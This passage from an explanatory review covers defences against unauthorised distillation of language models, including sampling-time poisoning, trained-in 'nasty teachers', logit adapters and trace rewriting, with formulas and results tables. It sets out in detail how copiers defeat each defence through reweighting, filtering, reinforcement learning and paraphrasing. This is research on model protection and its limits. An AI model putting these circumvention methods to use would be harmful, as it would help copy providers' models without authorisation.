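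Hartman and colleagues found a weaker effect in a smaller experiment. They collected four ADS replies to each MATH problem and kept one, choosing a correct reply where they could. This raised the share of correct traces in the training set from 37% to 72%, well above the 56% from an ordinary teacher answering once. But their student, a Gemma 3 model with one billion weights, improved only from 7.9% to 11.0%. The problems may be too hard for such a small student, as they may have been in the original MATH results.

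### Choosing the first word

Some services let the user write the beginning of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Libon and colleagues used this feature, called prefill, to start every reply with the word "First". Student accuracy rose by about five more points at every query budget. With the larger budgets, the student almost fully recovered at all five strengths.

One word can make this much difference because ADS works best when the teacher is uncertain about the next token. Suppose there are two possible tokens and ADS multiplies the odds of the harmful one by $e\approx2.7$. If the teacher gave each token 50%, the harmful one rises to 73%. If the teacher gave the harmful token 1%, it rises to only 2.7%. Libon and colleagues found that replies beginning with "First" leave the teacher more certain about later tokens, and that ADS then changes the teacher's top-ranked token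 less often.

Some providers have disabled prefill, but Libon and colleagues expect that any other user input that makes the teacher more certain would weaken ADS similarly.

### Distillation as a game

Allouah and colleagues treated distillation as a game to try to work out mathematically what a sensible student would do. The teacher moves first by choosing which distribution of outputs to release, and the student then chooses how much to learn from each output.

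Let $p_T(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the ordinary teacher gives the output $y$ to the prompt $x$, $\tilde p$ the distribution it releases after applying a defence, and $q$ the distribution that the student effectively trains on. A function $v(x,y)$ measures how much the student would gain from training on that output. The teacher tries to minimise the average value, while the student tries to maximise it:

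$$\min_{\tilde p}\ \max_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big]$$

Both sides have limits. The teacher must stay close to its ordinary outputs, or customers would get nonsense. The student must stay close to what the teacher released, because it can emphasise or ignore outputs but can't invent new ones. Allouah and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

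$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\tilde p)=\sum_y q(y\mid x)\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{\tilde p(y\mid x)}$$

The student's average divergence from the released outputs over all prompts can be at most a budget $\rho$, and the teacher's average divergence from its ordinary outputs can be at most a budget $\varepsilon$. The student is passive when $\rho=0$.

If the other side's choice is fixed, each side's best response has a simple form:

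$$q^*(y\mid x)\propto\tilde p(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta v(x,y)},\qquad \tilde p^*(y\mid x)\propto p_T(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}$$

The symbol $\propto$ means the probabilities still have to be scaled to add up to one. The student gives exponentially more weight to valuable outputs, and the teacher makes them exponentially rarer. The numbers $\beta$ and $\lambda$ depend on the two budgets.

ADS is a special case of the teacher's response. A natural choice of $v$ is the rate at which the student's loss on the protected task falls when the student trains on the output. Then $v = -\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the ADS penalty, so $e^{-\lambda v}$ becomes $e^{\lambda\Delta}$, the factor by which ADS multiplies a token's probability at temperature 1. ADS has to work one token at a time, although the theorem applies to whole outputs.

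Putting the two formulas together reveals a weakness. If the teacher uses its best response and the student reweights the result with the same $v$ and with $\beta=\lambda$, the exponents cancel:

$$p_T(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}\,e^{\lambda v(x,y)}=p_T(y\mid x)$$

The student is then in effect learning from the ordinary teacher again, so in this idealised setting a copier can reverse ADS. Savani and colleagues had found the same fault in earlier defences. Real copiers can't reverse ADS perfectly, because they have to estimate $v$ with their own model and can't give extra weight to a good trace that the teacher never produced.

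### Learning more from the better traces

To find out how close a real copier could get, Allouah and colleagues built a student that follows this rule. For each small training batch of traces, it computes the direction in which its parameters should move to improve at the task, then gives each trace a value $v$ based on how well it would push them that way. It weights each trace by $e^{\beta v}$, with $\beta=0.5$, so a trace whose value is four units higher than another's gets $e^2\approx7.4$ times the weight. The student makes no new queries and doesn't edit the traces.

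The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs. Product-of-Experts is their own defence.

| | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no defence | 87 | 57 | 57 |
| GSM8K, ADS | 82 | 34 | 52 |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 |
| MATH, no defence | 62 | 15 | 15 |
| MATH, ADS | 61 | 9 | 13 |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60 | 9 | 13 |

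Against ADS, the adaptive student scored about 50% higher than the passive one on both benchmarks. On GSM8K, ADS lowered the passive student's score by 23 points, and reweighting recovered about three quarters of that loss. The adaptive student still lost about five points, roughly as many as the teacher. Libon and colleagues also found that the student and teacher had similar losses after careful cleaning.

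The adaptive student's one advantage over the passive student is a held-out set of problems, which it can use to identify useful traces. Its gain seems to come from avoiding damaged traces, not from learning mathematics directly from those problems, because it did no better than the passive student when the teacher was undefended.

The two groups appear to disagree about how well simple filters work. Allouah and colleagues discarded every trace that contained an unexpected alphabet or repeated a token more than eight times in a row. Against ADS, this raised the passive student's score by less than three points, and the adaptive student still scored almost 16 points higher. The results probably differ because Allouah and colleagues discarded whole traces, whereas Libon and colleagues removed only the repetition, so they could still use a correct solution that was followed by 50 lines of "xD".

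In the same study, replacing the three-billion-weight proxy with a smaller model from the same family, while leaving $\lambda$ unchanged, cut the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K from 82% to 21%. Roughly halving $\lambda$ brought it back to 82%. A provider would therefore have to recalibrate ADS whenever it changed the proxy, or risk making its own model much less accurate.

### A cheaper defence

The game also gives a recipe for new defences, since any measure of an output's value leads to one. For Product-of-Experts (PoE), Allouah and colleagues chose a measure that is easy to compute, the gap between the teacher's log-probability and the proxy student's:

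$$v(x,y)=\log p_T(y\mid x)-\log p_S(y\mid x)$$

The gap is large for outputs that the teacher finds natural and the student would rarely write, which are plausibly the ones the student can learn most from. Substituting it into the teacher's best response gives

$$\tilde p(y\mid x)\propto p_T(y\mid x)^{1-\gamma}\,p_S(y\mid x)^{\gamma}$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, replaces $\lambda$ and sets how much influence the proxy has. In practice, PoE applies the formula to each token.

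The teacher in the earlier example gives 60% to "so", 30% to "therefore" and 10% to "wait". If the proxy gives them 20%, 60% and 20%, then with $\gamma=0.65$, the value used on GSM8K, the new probabilities are about 32%, 51% and 17%. "So" drops because it has a low probability under the proxy. "Wait" stays in last place because it has a low probability under both models, whereas ADS can promote a token that is unlikely under the teacher.

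PoE is also faster, taking 1.6 times as long as ordinary generation on GSM8K, compared with 2.9 times for ADS. The language model that graded the ADS traces rated PoE's as easier to check, and its grades agreed well with a human rater's on a sample of 30. PoE traces tend to be shorter and more polished than the ordinary teacher's, with less hesitation and backtracking.

Against the adaptive student, PoE held GSM8K accuracy about two points lower than ADS did, but each figure has a standard error of more than one point, so the table doesn't show which defence protects better. PoE does about as well with less computation and more readable text, which makes it the better choice of the two. But it works partly by making a strong model write more like a weak one. If a provider's customers pay for things that a small free model can't do, PoE may remove some of them.

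### Distillation followed by reinforcement learning

All of these experiments stop when the student has finished imitating the teacher, but a company building a competitive model would probably keep training the student. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al.) points out that DeepSeek alternated between fine-tuning and RL when it developed R1.

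They first checked whether RL is worth the effort for someone copying a model. They trained eight base models, with between half a billion and eight billion weights, on the same mathematics questions by distillation and, separately, by RL. RL gave the better result for seven of the eight. Five models were small enough to train with both methods in sequence, and for these, distillation followed by RL beat either method alone. It beat RL alone by about one point or less for three Qwen models, but by more than six points for a Llama model and a Gemma model.

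This seems to contradict DeepSeek's experiment, in which distillation easily beat RL on a 32-billion-weight model. But DeepSeek's student learned from R1, an exceptionally strong teacher, and from 800,000 samples, while Javaheri and colleagues mostly used a 14-billion-weight teacher and took one trace per question. Someone copying a frontier model is in a situation closer to DeepSeek's, but has good reason to use both methods in either case.

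Distillation and RL complement each other because they improve different things. Javaheri and colleagues measured "pass@k", the chance that a model gets at least one right answer in $k$ attempts. The RL models did better with one attempt, while the distilled models did better with many. Distillation gives the student some chance of solving a wider range of problems. This provides the occasional successes RL needs to learn from, and RL then makes those solutions more reliable. If this is right, a copier only needs traces good enough to get RL started.

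The team then tested ADS at three strengths. The low, mild and high settings reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. The main student was Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights, and the team repeated the low and mild tests on Llama 3.2 with three billion. The table gives average accuracy on GSM8K and two sets of harder problems.

| Traces used for distillation | Qwen 0.5B, before RL | Qwen 0.5B, after RL | Llama 3B, before RL | Llama 3B, after RL |
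|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Ordinary | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| ADS, low | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| ADS, mild | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| ADS, high | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

For the Qwen student, the low and mild settings no longer had an effect after RL. The high setting did lasting harm, and the copier would have done better without distillation. But that setting also reduced the provider's own accuracy by 86%, which left its model not worth copying.

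The Qwen result is weaker evidence than it looks. Ordinary traces left that student only 0.3 points ahead of RL alone, so ADS had almost no benefit to remove. The best evidence for the claim comes from Minerva, one of the harder sets, where ordinary traces gave a lead of 2.5 points over RL alone and traces from the low and mild settings gave almost the same lead.

The Llama student gave the opposite result. Training on ordinary traces raised its score after RL by 3.6 points, but training on ADS traces removed that benefit and left it two to three points below a model trained by RL alone. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that ADS can sometimes be effective, and suggest that this student may have had a worse teacher. That may be true, but the copier still ends up with a worse model.

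RL alone therefore can't be relied on to cancel ADS. However, Javaheri and colleagues trained on unprocessed traces, which still contained the repetition. A copier could delete the repetition, retry the wrong answers, reweight the rest and then do RL. These experiments don't test that combination, which is probably the one a provider should worry about most.

### Raising the copier's costs

Defenders can reply that a defence doesn't have to be unbreakable. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) describe their method, which changes the style of replies to a suspected copier, as a "low-cost deterrent". It is meant to make the copier spend money on bad data and then more on cleaning it. In his talk on the work of Savani and colleagues, Kolter saw value in "at least a period" during which closed models stay ahead of open ones, so that people have time to understand what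 the models can do. On this view, a defence that delayed copying by six months would be useful even if every copier eventually succeeded.

The reply is reasonable in principle, but ADS adds little to the copier's costs. Deleting repetition takes a short script and very little computing power. RL adds no expense if the copier already planned to do it. Reweighting requires extra gradient calculations during training, but no new data. The clearest expense comes from doubling the query budget, since the copier then pays twice as much to use the teacher.

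A provider that applies ADS to everyone slows down every reply. Suppose copiers account for 1% of its traffic. With the overhead measured on GSM8K, ADS would add 193 units of generation time for every 100 units of ordinary use, while copiers that doubled their queries would buy one extra unit. Even if a larger teacher reduced the overhead to 10%, the provider would use ten extra units to make copiers buy one, and its honest customers would also get worse answers.

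The delay is unlikely to be long either, because the repetition is easy to spot and the companies that the US agencies accuse reportedly already run quality checks.

Subtler damage should be harder to repair. Ngo and Chattopadhyay tested whether rewriting the traces could undo their own defence. A tool that paraphrases text didn't help the copier, but a 14-billion-weight language model rewrote the traces so well that students could learn from them again. A company able to train large models could afford to do this. However, the teacher had only 12 billion weights. A copier who owns a model larger than the teacher has less need to copy it, and someone copying a frontier model wouldn't have a rewriter of equal ability. The experiment doesn't show how well a weaker model could repair a frontier model's traces.

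Deterrence makes more sense when extra queries are hard to get. If each additional call increases the risk of losing an account, a copier may be unable to double its query budget at any price. In that case ADS would supplement the provider's access limits and depend on the provider's ability to enforce them.

Like the original experiments, these tests of ADS used small models, so they don't show how damaged traces would affect a much larger student. They also covered only mathematics, which probably favours the copier because a program can check the answers, making it easy to discard mistakes and to run RL. Much of programming has the same advantage, and Anthropic reported that coding was a main target of the campaigns it detected. A copier collecting legal advice or medical explanations can still delete the repetition, but has no answer key for deciding which replies to ask for again.

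## Teachers altered so that their outputs teach badly

ADS changes how each token is sampled but leaves the teacher's weights unchanged. A provider can instead train the teacher beforehand so that students learn poorly from its ordinary output. The provider then doesn't need to run a proxy student on every request. The idea comes from research on image classifiers, which are simpler to copy and study.

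### Prediction poisoning

An image classifier returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as 90% cat, 8% dog and 2% lorry. A copier sends it many pictures and trains a student on the replies. Early defences kept the top class the same but made the probabilities less precise, for example by rounding them. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) tested the extreme version, in which the service returns only the name of the top class. Against a copier with 50,000 queries, this lowered the student's accuracy by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The largest loss was 23.4 points, on a set of 200 bird species.

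Their own defence changes the probabilities so that they push the student's training in the wrong direction. Let $y$ be the true prediction, $\tilde y$ the released one, and $G$ a matrix whose rows are the gradients of the student's log-probabilities, one row per class. Training on $y$ moves the student's weights in the direction $G^\top y$. The service picks the $\tilde y$ that maximises

$$\left\|\frac{G^\top\tilde y}{\|G^\top\tilde y\|}-\frac{G^\top y}{\|G^\top y\|}\right\|^2$$

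while keeping $\tilde y$ within a set distance of $y$. The expression grows with the angle between the two training directions. The provider can't see the student, so it computes $G$ with a stand-in network. At a cost of 1 to 2% in the service's own accuracy, the copier's accuracy fell by 30 to 53% on handwritten digits and by 13 to 28% on the birds.

Prediction poisoning needs no retraining, but the service has to do the calculation for every query. In that respect it is a precursor of ADS.

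### The nasty teacher and its defeat

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, moved the damage into the weights. They first train a classifier $A$ in the normal way and freeze it. Then they train a second network $T$, the "nasty teacher", to minimise

$$-\log p_T(y\mid x)\;-\;\omega\,\tau^2\,D_{\text{KL}}\!\big(p_T^{\tau}\,\|\,p_A^{\tau}\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct class of the picture $x$, and the superscript $\tau$ means that softmax uses a raised temperature. The first term keeps the nasty teacher accurate. The second makes its probabilities as different as possible from the normal network's, and its weight $\omega$ is small, between 0.004 and 0.01. Because the first term rewards a high probability for the correct class, the two networks differ mostly in the probabilities they give the wrong classes. A normal network scores one class far above the rest, while the nasty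 teacher may give high scores to both "bird" and "dog" for the same picture.

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the nasty teacher scored 77.42%, nearly the same as the normal network's 77.44%. A small student network, MobileNetV2, scored 69% when trained on the correct labels alone, 73% with help from the normal teacher, and 3% with the nasty teacher.

That figure overstates the protection. The copier in this experiment already had the correct labels, so after seeing a score of 3% it could train on those labels without the teacher and score 69%. Such a copier would lose only the four percentage points that distillation would have added.

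*Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022) then recovered much of even that. Its simpler method recomputes the teacher's probabilities at a very high temperature, which shrinks the false peaks relative to everything else, and mixes in the correct label. Its other method trains a series of networks, each to disagree with the one before it, and averages their outputs. The false peaks differ between networks, so averaging weakens them, while real similarities between classes tend to remain. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100.

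| Student | Labels only | Normal teacher | Nasty teacher | Nasty, high temperature | Nasty, averaged series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 68.9 | 72.8 | 3.2 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 71.4 | 74.4 | 63.7 | 74.0 | 75.2 |
| Plain network | 58.4 | 62.4 | 58.6 | 61.2 | 61.3 |

MobileNetV2 recovered more than half of the normal gain, and ShuffleNetV2 did slightly better than with the normal teacher. The correct labels don't explain the recovery, because the high temperature alone raised ShuffleNetV2 from 64.4% to 74.2% in a test without them. The nasty teacher's outputs still contained useful information, but the standard training recipe extracted it poorly.

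### Why this doesn't carry over to text

A nasty teacher harms models trained on its outputs through the probabilities it assigns to the wrong classes. Its top class is as accurate as before, so a copier who sees only that class is barely affected.

Most users of a language model receive only the chosen token at each step, not the probabilities behind it. If the software always picks the top token, a nasty language model with the same top tokens as a normal one would write the same text. If the software samples, it will sometimes draw one of the false peaks, and paying customers will get the bad token too. Most customers of a classifier can ignore the probabilities of wrong classes, but in a language model the probabilities of lower-ranked tokens help determine what the text says. A defence for text therefore has to change the words without making them useless to a reader.

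### DOGe: retraining the last layer

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, proposed a trained-in defence against copiers who see only text. The name stands for "defensive output generation". They retrain only the teacher's last layer, which converts the model's internal state into the score $z_v$ for each token. The procedure is as follows:

1. The teacher answers questions from a dataset such as GSM8K, and its answers become the training data.
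2. The provider freezes every layer except the last.
3. At each token, it compares the teacher's probabilities $p_T$ with those of a proxy student, $p_S$.
4. It adjusts the last layer to lower the loss below, and repeats this for 100 steps.

$$L=L_{\text{SFT}}-\lambda\,m\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)$$

The first part, $L_{\text{SFT}}$, is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which keeps the teacher close to its original answers. The second part drives the teacher's predictions away from the proxy's. The switch $m$ is 1 for reasoning tokens and 0 for the final answer, so the second part applies only to the reasoning. Li and colleagues print a plus sign before the second part, but they describe it as a term to maximise, which requires a minus. The proxy has to share the teacher's vocabulary. Adding a second proxy changed the results by less than one point.

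The divergence in this loss is the average of $\log p_T-\log p_S$ over the teacher's tokens. Allouah and colleagues used the same gap to measure an output's value to a student, and their Product-of-Experts defence works by shrinking it, whereas DOGe widens it. Both defences can hurt a student because the gap is large either when the teacher has knowledge the student lacks or when its text is odd. Retraining the last layer is unlikely to add much knowledge, so DOGe probably widens the gap mainly by making the text odder.

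Li and colleagues report that defending the 7-billion-weight teacher from the ADS experiments raised its score by 1.5 points on GSM8K and 0.8 on MATH, and lowered it by 2.4 points on one set of common-sense questions and 0.1 on another. A Llama student with one billion weights dropped by 9 to 21 points across the four benchmarks, and a Gemma student of the same size dropped by 20 to 39. The largest drop was on common-sense questions, although the defensive training had used only mathematics.

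It isn't clear what those drops are relative to. One passage defines the comparison student as one distilled from the undefended teacher, and another as the student before any distillation. Distilling from the defended teacher might still have improved the student if the first definition is right, but it made the student worse if the second is.

The method is sensitive to $\lambda$, which defaults to $3\times10^{-5}$. A third of that value gave modest protection, while roughly three times that value reduced both the teacher's and the student's performance to nearly zero.

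Li and colleagues also used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether the defended reasoning sounded natural. They report that 19 to 31% of it did not, depending on the benchmark. These figures are rough at best, because they say they judged 30 samples per benchmark, which can't yield percentages such as 22 or 31. They also give no figure for the undefended teacher. One printed example mixes languages and contains meaningless words, though it ends with the correct answer. The example they call typical is coherent but full of doubts and unnecessary checks. A customer reading it might reasonably conclude that the model was unsure of its answer, even though the answer was correct.

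Dao and colleagues reran DOGe with the official code and could not get protection comparable to the original result. In some runs, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K collapsed to about 31%. In the usable runs, the teacher scored 83 to 87%, down from about 89%, and the student scored 55 to 57%, compared with an average of 57.5% when it learned from an undefended teacher. Their student had three billion weights instead of one billion, which may account for part of the difference, and they were promoting a rival method. Even so, a provider would want to see someone else repeat the original result before relying on it.

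### Protecting the probabilities themselves

Some services return probabilities along with the text, and these are better training material than the text alone. In *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) protect these probabilities against distillation. They keep the teacher frozen and multiply its scores by a trained matrix before release.

Their measure of what a copier can learn from the scores is conditional mutual information. Let $X$ be the text so far, $Y$ the correct next token and $Z$ the teacher's scores. Then

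$$I(X;Z\mid Y)=H(X\mid Y)-H(X\mid Z,Y)$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. In plain words, it is how much the scores reveal about the text so far to someone who already knows the correct next token. Suppose that two half-finished solutions both continue with "so". In one, the runner-up is "therefore", and in the other it is "wait", because the last step looked doubtful. The correct token is the same in both cases, but the runners-up reveal something about the reasoning that led there. If the scores showed only the correct token, the quantity would be zero, and the copier would be back to ordinary fine-tuning on text.

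Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying the scores by a matrix can never increase this quantity. The proof doesn't guarantee a decrease, because an invertible matrix leaves the quantity unchanged. Anyone who knew the matrix could recover the original scores. Their matrix is the identity plus a small correction, and most matrices of that form are invertible.

The practical protection comes from how they train the matrix. A stand-in student computes the gradient $g$ it would get from the original scores and the gradient $g'$ it would get from the altered ones. Training then minimises

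$$L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\cos(g,g')$$

The first term keeps the correct token likely, and the second turns the student's training away from its proper direction, much as prediction poisoning does for images. By the end of training, the two gradients were about 101 degrees apart.

Altering the teacher lowered its accuracy on a 500-problem subset of MATH from 53.8% to 50.4%. A student with three billion weights scored 49.4% after fine-tuning on correct solutions alone, 50.8% when it also learned from the ordinary scores, and 44.0% with the altered ones. On GSM8K the same three figures were 68.4%, 73.1% and 71.7%, so the student kept about 70% of the benefit of having the scores. Protection was also weaker against students that the defender hadn't trained against. On GSM8K, these students lost an average of 4.5 points, compared with 8.8 for the stand-in models used in training, even though both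 groups came from the same model families.

The damaged students made recognisable mistakes. One correctly worked out three bakery bills as $204, $160 and $330, added them to get $794 instead of $694, and then repeated "794" over and over.

The defended teacher's text stays fluent and correct in the printed examples, which helps customers but also anyone copying the text. A provider could protect its probabilities more simply by not returning them, so the matrix is useful mainly to providers whose customers need the probabilities, for instance to judge how confident the model is. None of the four distillation methods tested tried to estimate the matrix and undo its effect.

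### Balancing usefulness and protection

Dao and colleagues call their method conflict-aware logit adapters (CALA). A logit is the score $z_v$, and an adapter is a small added network. At each step, the adapter takes the teacher's internal state as input and adds a correction to the scores, while the teacher itself stays frozen.

The adapter is trained with two losses. The usefulness loss keeps the corrected probabilities close to the teacher's original ones and compatible with a prediction taken from one of the teacher's middle layers, which helps keep the text fluent. For the protection loss, a proxy student takes one temporary training step that makes it worse at imitating the teacher's traces. The adapter then learns to shift the teacher's predictions towards those of the worsened proxy, but only among the proxy's 50 most likely tokens.

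The two losses often call for opposite changes. If the provider simply adds them with a fixed weight, the usefulness loss can cancel the protection at some moments in training and be too weak at others. CALA sets the weight afresh at every step. Let $g_u$ be the gradient of the usefulness loss and $g_a$ that of the protection loss. The adapter follows $g_u+\lambda g_a$, where

$$\lambda=\max\!\left(0,\ \kappa-\frac{\langle g_u,g_a\rangle}{\|g_a\|^2}\right)$$

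and $\kappa$ is 0.5. The fraction measures how much protection the usefulness step already provides. If it is 0.7, $\lambda$ is zero and the adapter follows the usefulness gradient alone. If the gradients are unrelated, the fraction is 0 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. If they conflict and it is −1, $\lambda$ rises to 1.5. Dao and colleagues show that this is the smallest change to the usefulness step that still guarantees a minimum of progress on protection.

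The table compares the defences on GSM8K. The CALA and ADS figures are averages over three runs. The last column shows how much of the gain from distillation each defence removed, calculated from the student's undistilled baseline of 43.5%.

| Defence | Teacher | Student | Share of gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 57.5 | – |
| CALA, mild | 89.4 | 56.1 | 10% |
| ADS, mild | 89.2 | 60.5 | none |
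| CALA, medium | 83.0 | 52.2 | 38% |
| ADS, medium | 84.5 | 56.3 | 9% |
| CALA, strong | 79.9 | 47.7 | 70% |
| ADS, strong | 79.1 | 50.8 | 48% |
| DOGe, usable runs | 82.9–86.9 | 55.0–57.0 | 4–18% |

CALA does better than ADS at each of these settings, and its text is more fluent. At the strong setting, a language model grading fluency out of 100 gave CALA's text 88 and ADS's 65. But at the mild setting, the only one here that customers might not notice, CALA removes about a tenth of the copier's gain, which is within the variation between runs.

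On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, the student scored 25.6% before distillation and 51.2% after learning from an undefended teacher. With CALA strong enough to lower the teacher's own score by about two points, the student still scored 48.0%, keeping seven eighths of the gain. Dao and colleagues trained the adapter only on mathematics, so a provider could probably strengthen the defence with broader training data.

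The evidence for the conflict rule itself is weak. Without the rule, the student scored 42.0% when the teacher scored about 67%. With it, the student scored 34.2% at a similar teacher accuracy, but that figure comes from a single run. Three runs at the same setting averaged 39.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

CALA also held up less well than ADS against a simple filter. Dao and colleagues had the copier discard the 20% of traces that were least likely under its base model. At a teacher accuracy of about 79%, this raised the CALA student's accuracy from 47.3% to 51.8%, while the ADS student's was almost unchanged at 50.0%. The CALA student therefore went from scoring below the ADS student to scoring above it. The team did not test paraphrasing or selecting traces with a checker, and the experiments on adaptive students suggest that a serious copier would try more than one filter.

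At the highest strength, CALA also has some strange failures. In one example, the teacher's reasoning was about a thousand blank lines, followed by a wrong answer.

### Trained-in changes compared with changes at each request

| | Extra work per request | Turning it off | Changing its strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | Two passes through a proxy | Set $\lambda$ to zero | Change $\lambda$ |
| DOGe | None | Swap in the original last layer | Retrain |
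| Fang and colleagues | One small matrix multiplication | Skip the matrix | Retrain |
| CALA | One small adapter | Set the adapter's strength to zero | Change the adapter's strength |

The clearest advantage of training the defence into the teacher is its low overhead when the model runs. CALA took only 22% longer per batch than the undefended teacher, a much smaller delay than with ADS, and used hardly any extra memory. DOGe adds no overhead, because its new last layer is the same size as the old one.

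A provider can exempt trusted customers from all four defences, though this is easier with some than others. ADS and CALA each have a number that the provider could set separately for every request, and at zero the customer gets the original teacher exactly. With DOGe, the provider has to store two versions of the last layer and send each request through the right one. This is manageable because that layer has about half a billion weights in a seven-billion-weight Qwen model. Exempting customers is hardest with a nasty teacher, because the whole network differs from the original and the provider has to run a second model.

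Methods that change outputs at each request, such as ADS, need less work when a provider updates its teacher. With an altered teacher, the provider has to train a new last layer, matrix or adapter and then check that the result hasn't collapsed. With ADS, it can keep the same proxy and stored gradient and only has to recheck the strength. For a company that releases a new model every few months, the retraining itself is light (100 steps for DOGe and 6,800 example solutions for CALA), but the checking could take longer.

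A developer who releases a model for download can protect it only by changing the weights, because users can choose not to run ADS. Li and colleagues say that DOGe's protection stays with the weights. However, anyone who has the weights can retrain the last layer, or train a student on the internal states beneath it, which DOGe does not change. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) describes another way to make a teacher "undistillable", using Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The altered Qwen model stayed within three points of the original on all seven reported measures. Reversing the sign of one number in the training objective makes the teacher easier to distil instead.

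## Rewriting or restyling the reasoning before release

The defences described so far change which tokens the teacher chooses, and this often makes the answer worse too. A provider can instead let the teacher solve the problem as usual, then rewrite only the reasoning. The answer stays correct, and a careful rewrite could also keep everything a reader wants to know. This works as a defence only if a student model learns less from the rewrite than from the original, even though a person can follow both, and it isn't obvious why it would.

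### What a student needs from a trace

Suppose a reasoning trace contains a wrong sum, then "Wait, that can't be right", then the correct sum. If someone deletes the mistake and the remark, a reader loses little, because they only want to understand a finished solution and can look ahead, skip a step or read the conclusion first. But a student model loses an example of when to stop and check, and it has to learn to write the solution one token at a time, with only the text so far to go on.

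Student models pick up their teacher's habits of wording. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compares word frequencies in answers to AIME 2024 problems. A model distilled from R1 used conversational expressions and logical connectors in about the same proportions as R1.

A 2025 experiment by Lippmann and Yang gives better evidence than imitation alone that a trace's style helps a student learn. They built a synthetic set of traces with a uniform style, and a student gained more from it than from the original set, which held more complex reasoning by a stronger model. Ngo and Chattopadhyay took this experiment as the starting point for their defence.

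Style and content are hard to separate in a reasoning trace. The word "wait", for example, is a mannerism that also marks where the model starts rechecking its work.

### Removing self-talk and moving conclusions forward

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes PART, a method that removes self-talk such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Let's" from a finished trace and moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the working that supports it. In one trace, "But wait, let me verify this again to be sure" becomes "Verification is necessary to ensure accuracy".

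The argument for removing self-talk concerns the size of the training signal. When a student trains on a token $x$, the squared length of the gradient with respect to its scores is

$$\|\nabla_z L\|^2=\sum_v p_S(v)^2+1-2\,p_S(x)$$

Suppose the student assigns a probability of 60% to "so", 30% to "therefore" and 10% to "wait". The formula gives 0.26 if the trace continues with "so" and 1.26, almost five times as much, if it continues with "wait". Ding and colleagues tracked words like "Hmm" and "Wait" during training and found that their probabilities stayed below average, so these words kept causing large updates. But a large update isn't always useful, since a misprint would cause one too.

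The new order puts results before the steps that produce them. Readers don't mind this, just as they don't mind that mathematicians often state a lemma before its proof, but it makes writing harder for a student model. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so a student that learns to write the total before adding up the items will often have to guess it.

GPT-4o rewrote the first set of about 17,000 traces. Ding and colleagues then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to rewrite traces, and used it to rewrite a second set of 114,000. For a teacher the size of R1, the small rewriter adds about 4% to the computation. The table shows student accuracy in per cent. The average covers MATH-500, AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond.

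| Student | Traces | Average, ordinary | Average, PART | AIME, ordinary | AIME, PART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17,000 | 32.4 | 25.9 | 15.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17,000 | 49.9 | 42.3 | 32.7 | 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17,000 | 60.8 | 49.8 | 43.8 | 25.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 | 69.8 | 63.7 | 54.2 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 114,000 | 56.1 | 43.6 | 46.7 | 28.5 |

Every student did worse when trained on PART traces than on ordinary ones, including a student ten times the size of those in the ADS experiments. Using the larger training set instead of the smaller one raised the seven-billion-parameter student's average score by 6.1 points with ordinary traces, but by only 1.3 points with PART traces.

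Ding and colleagues do not report the students' scores before distillation, so the share of the gain that PART removes is unknown. One comparison suggests that much of the gain remains. The largest student scored 46.9% on AIME after training on PART traces, about the same as the 47.0% that DeepSeek got from a Qwen model of that size with RL alone. Ding and colleagues also report only the combined effect of reordering the reasoning and removing the self-talk, so it is unclear which change contributes more.

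Readers seem to lose little from the rewriting. In a survey with 31 completed questionnaires, most participants judged PART traces about as informative as the originals and clearly more informative than summaries. The survey asked how much information the traces contained, but not how easily people could check the reasoning.

The changes are easy to detect. Self-talk keywords fell from 2.9% of the text to 0.4%, and counting them identified 88% of rewritten traces with a 1% false-alarm rate. Ding and colleagues see this as an advantage because it could help a provider recognise a student trained on its traces. However, a copier can use the same count to learn that it has received rewritten text.

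### Telling a language model to spoil the trace

The method in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* is more direct. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues give the finished trace to a second language model and tell it to make the trace unhelpful for distillation while keeping the answer.

The researchers also searched for a better rewriting instruction. DeepSeek-V3.1 proposed candidates, and the researchers fine-tuned three small proxy students on 100 traces rewritten under each one. They gave the resulting drops in accuracy to DeepSeek-V3.1, which proposed new candidates. After five rounds, the best instruction was to rewrite the trace in dense technical language, "obfuscating its clarity for a non-specialist audience".

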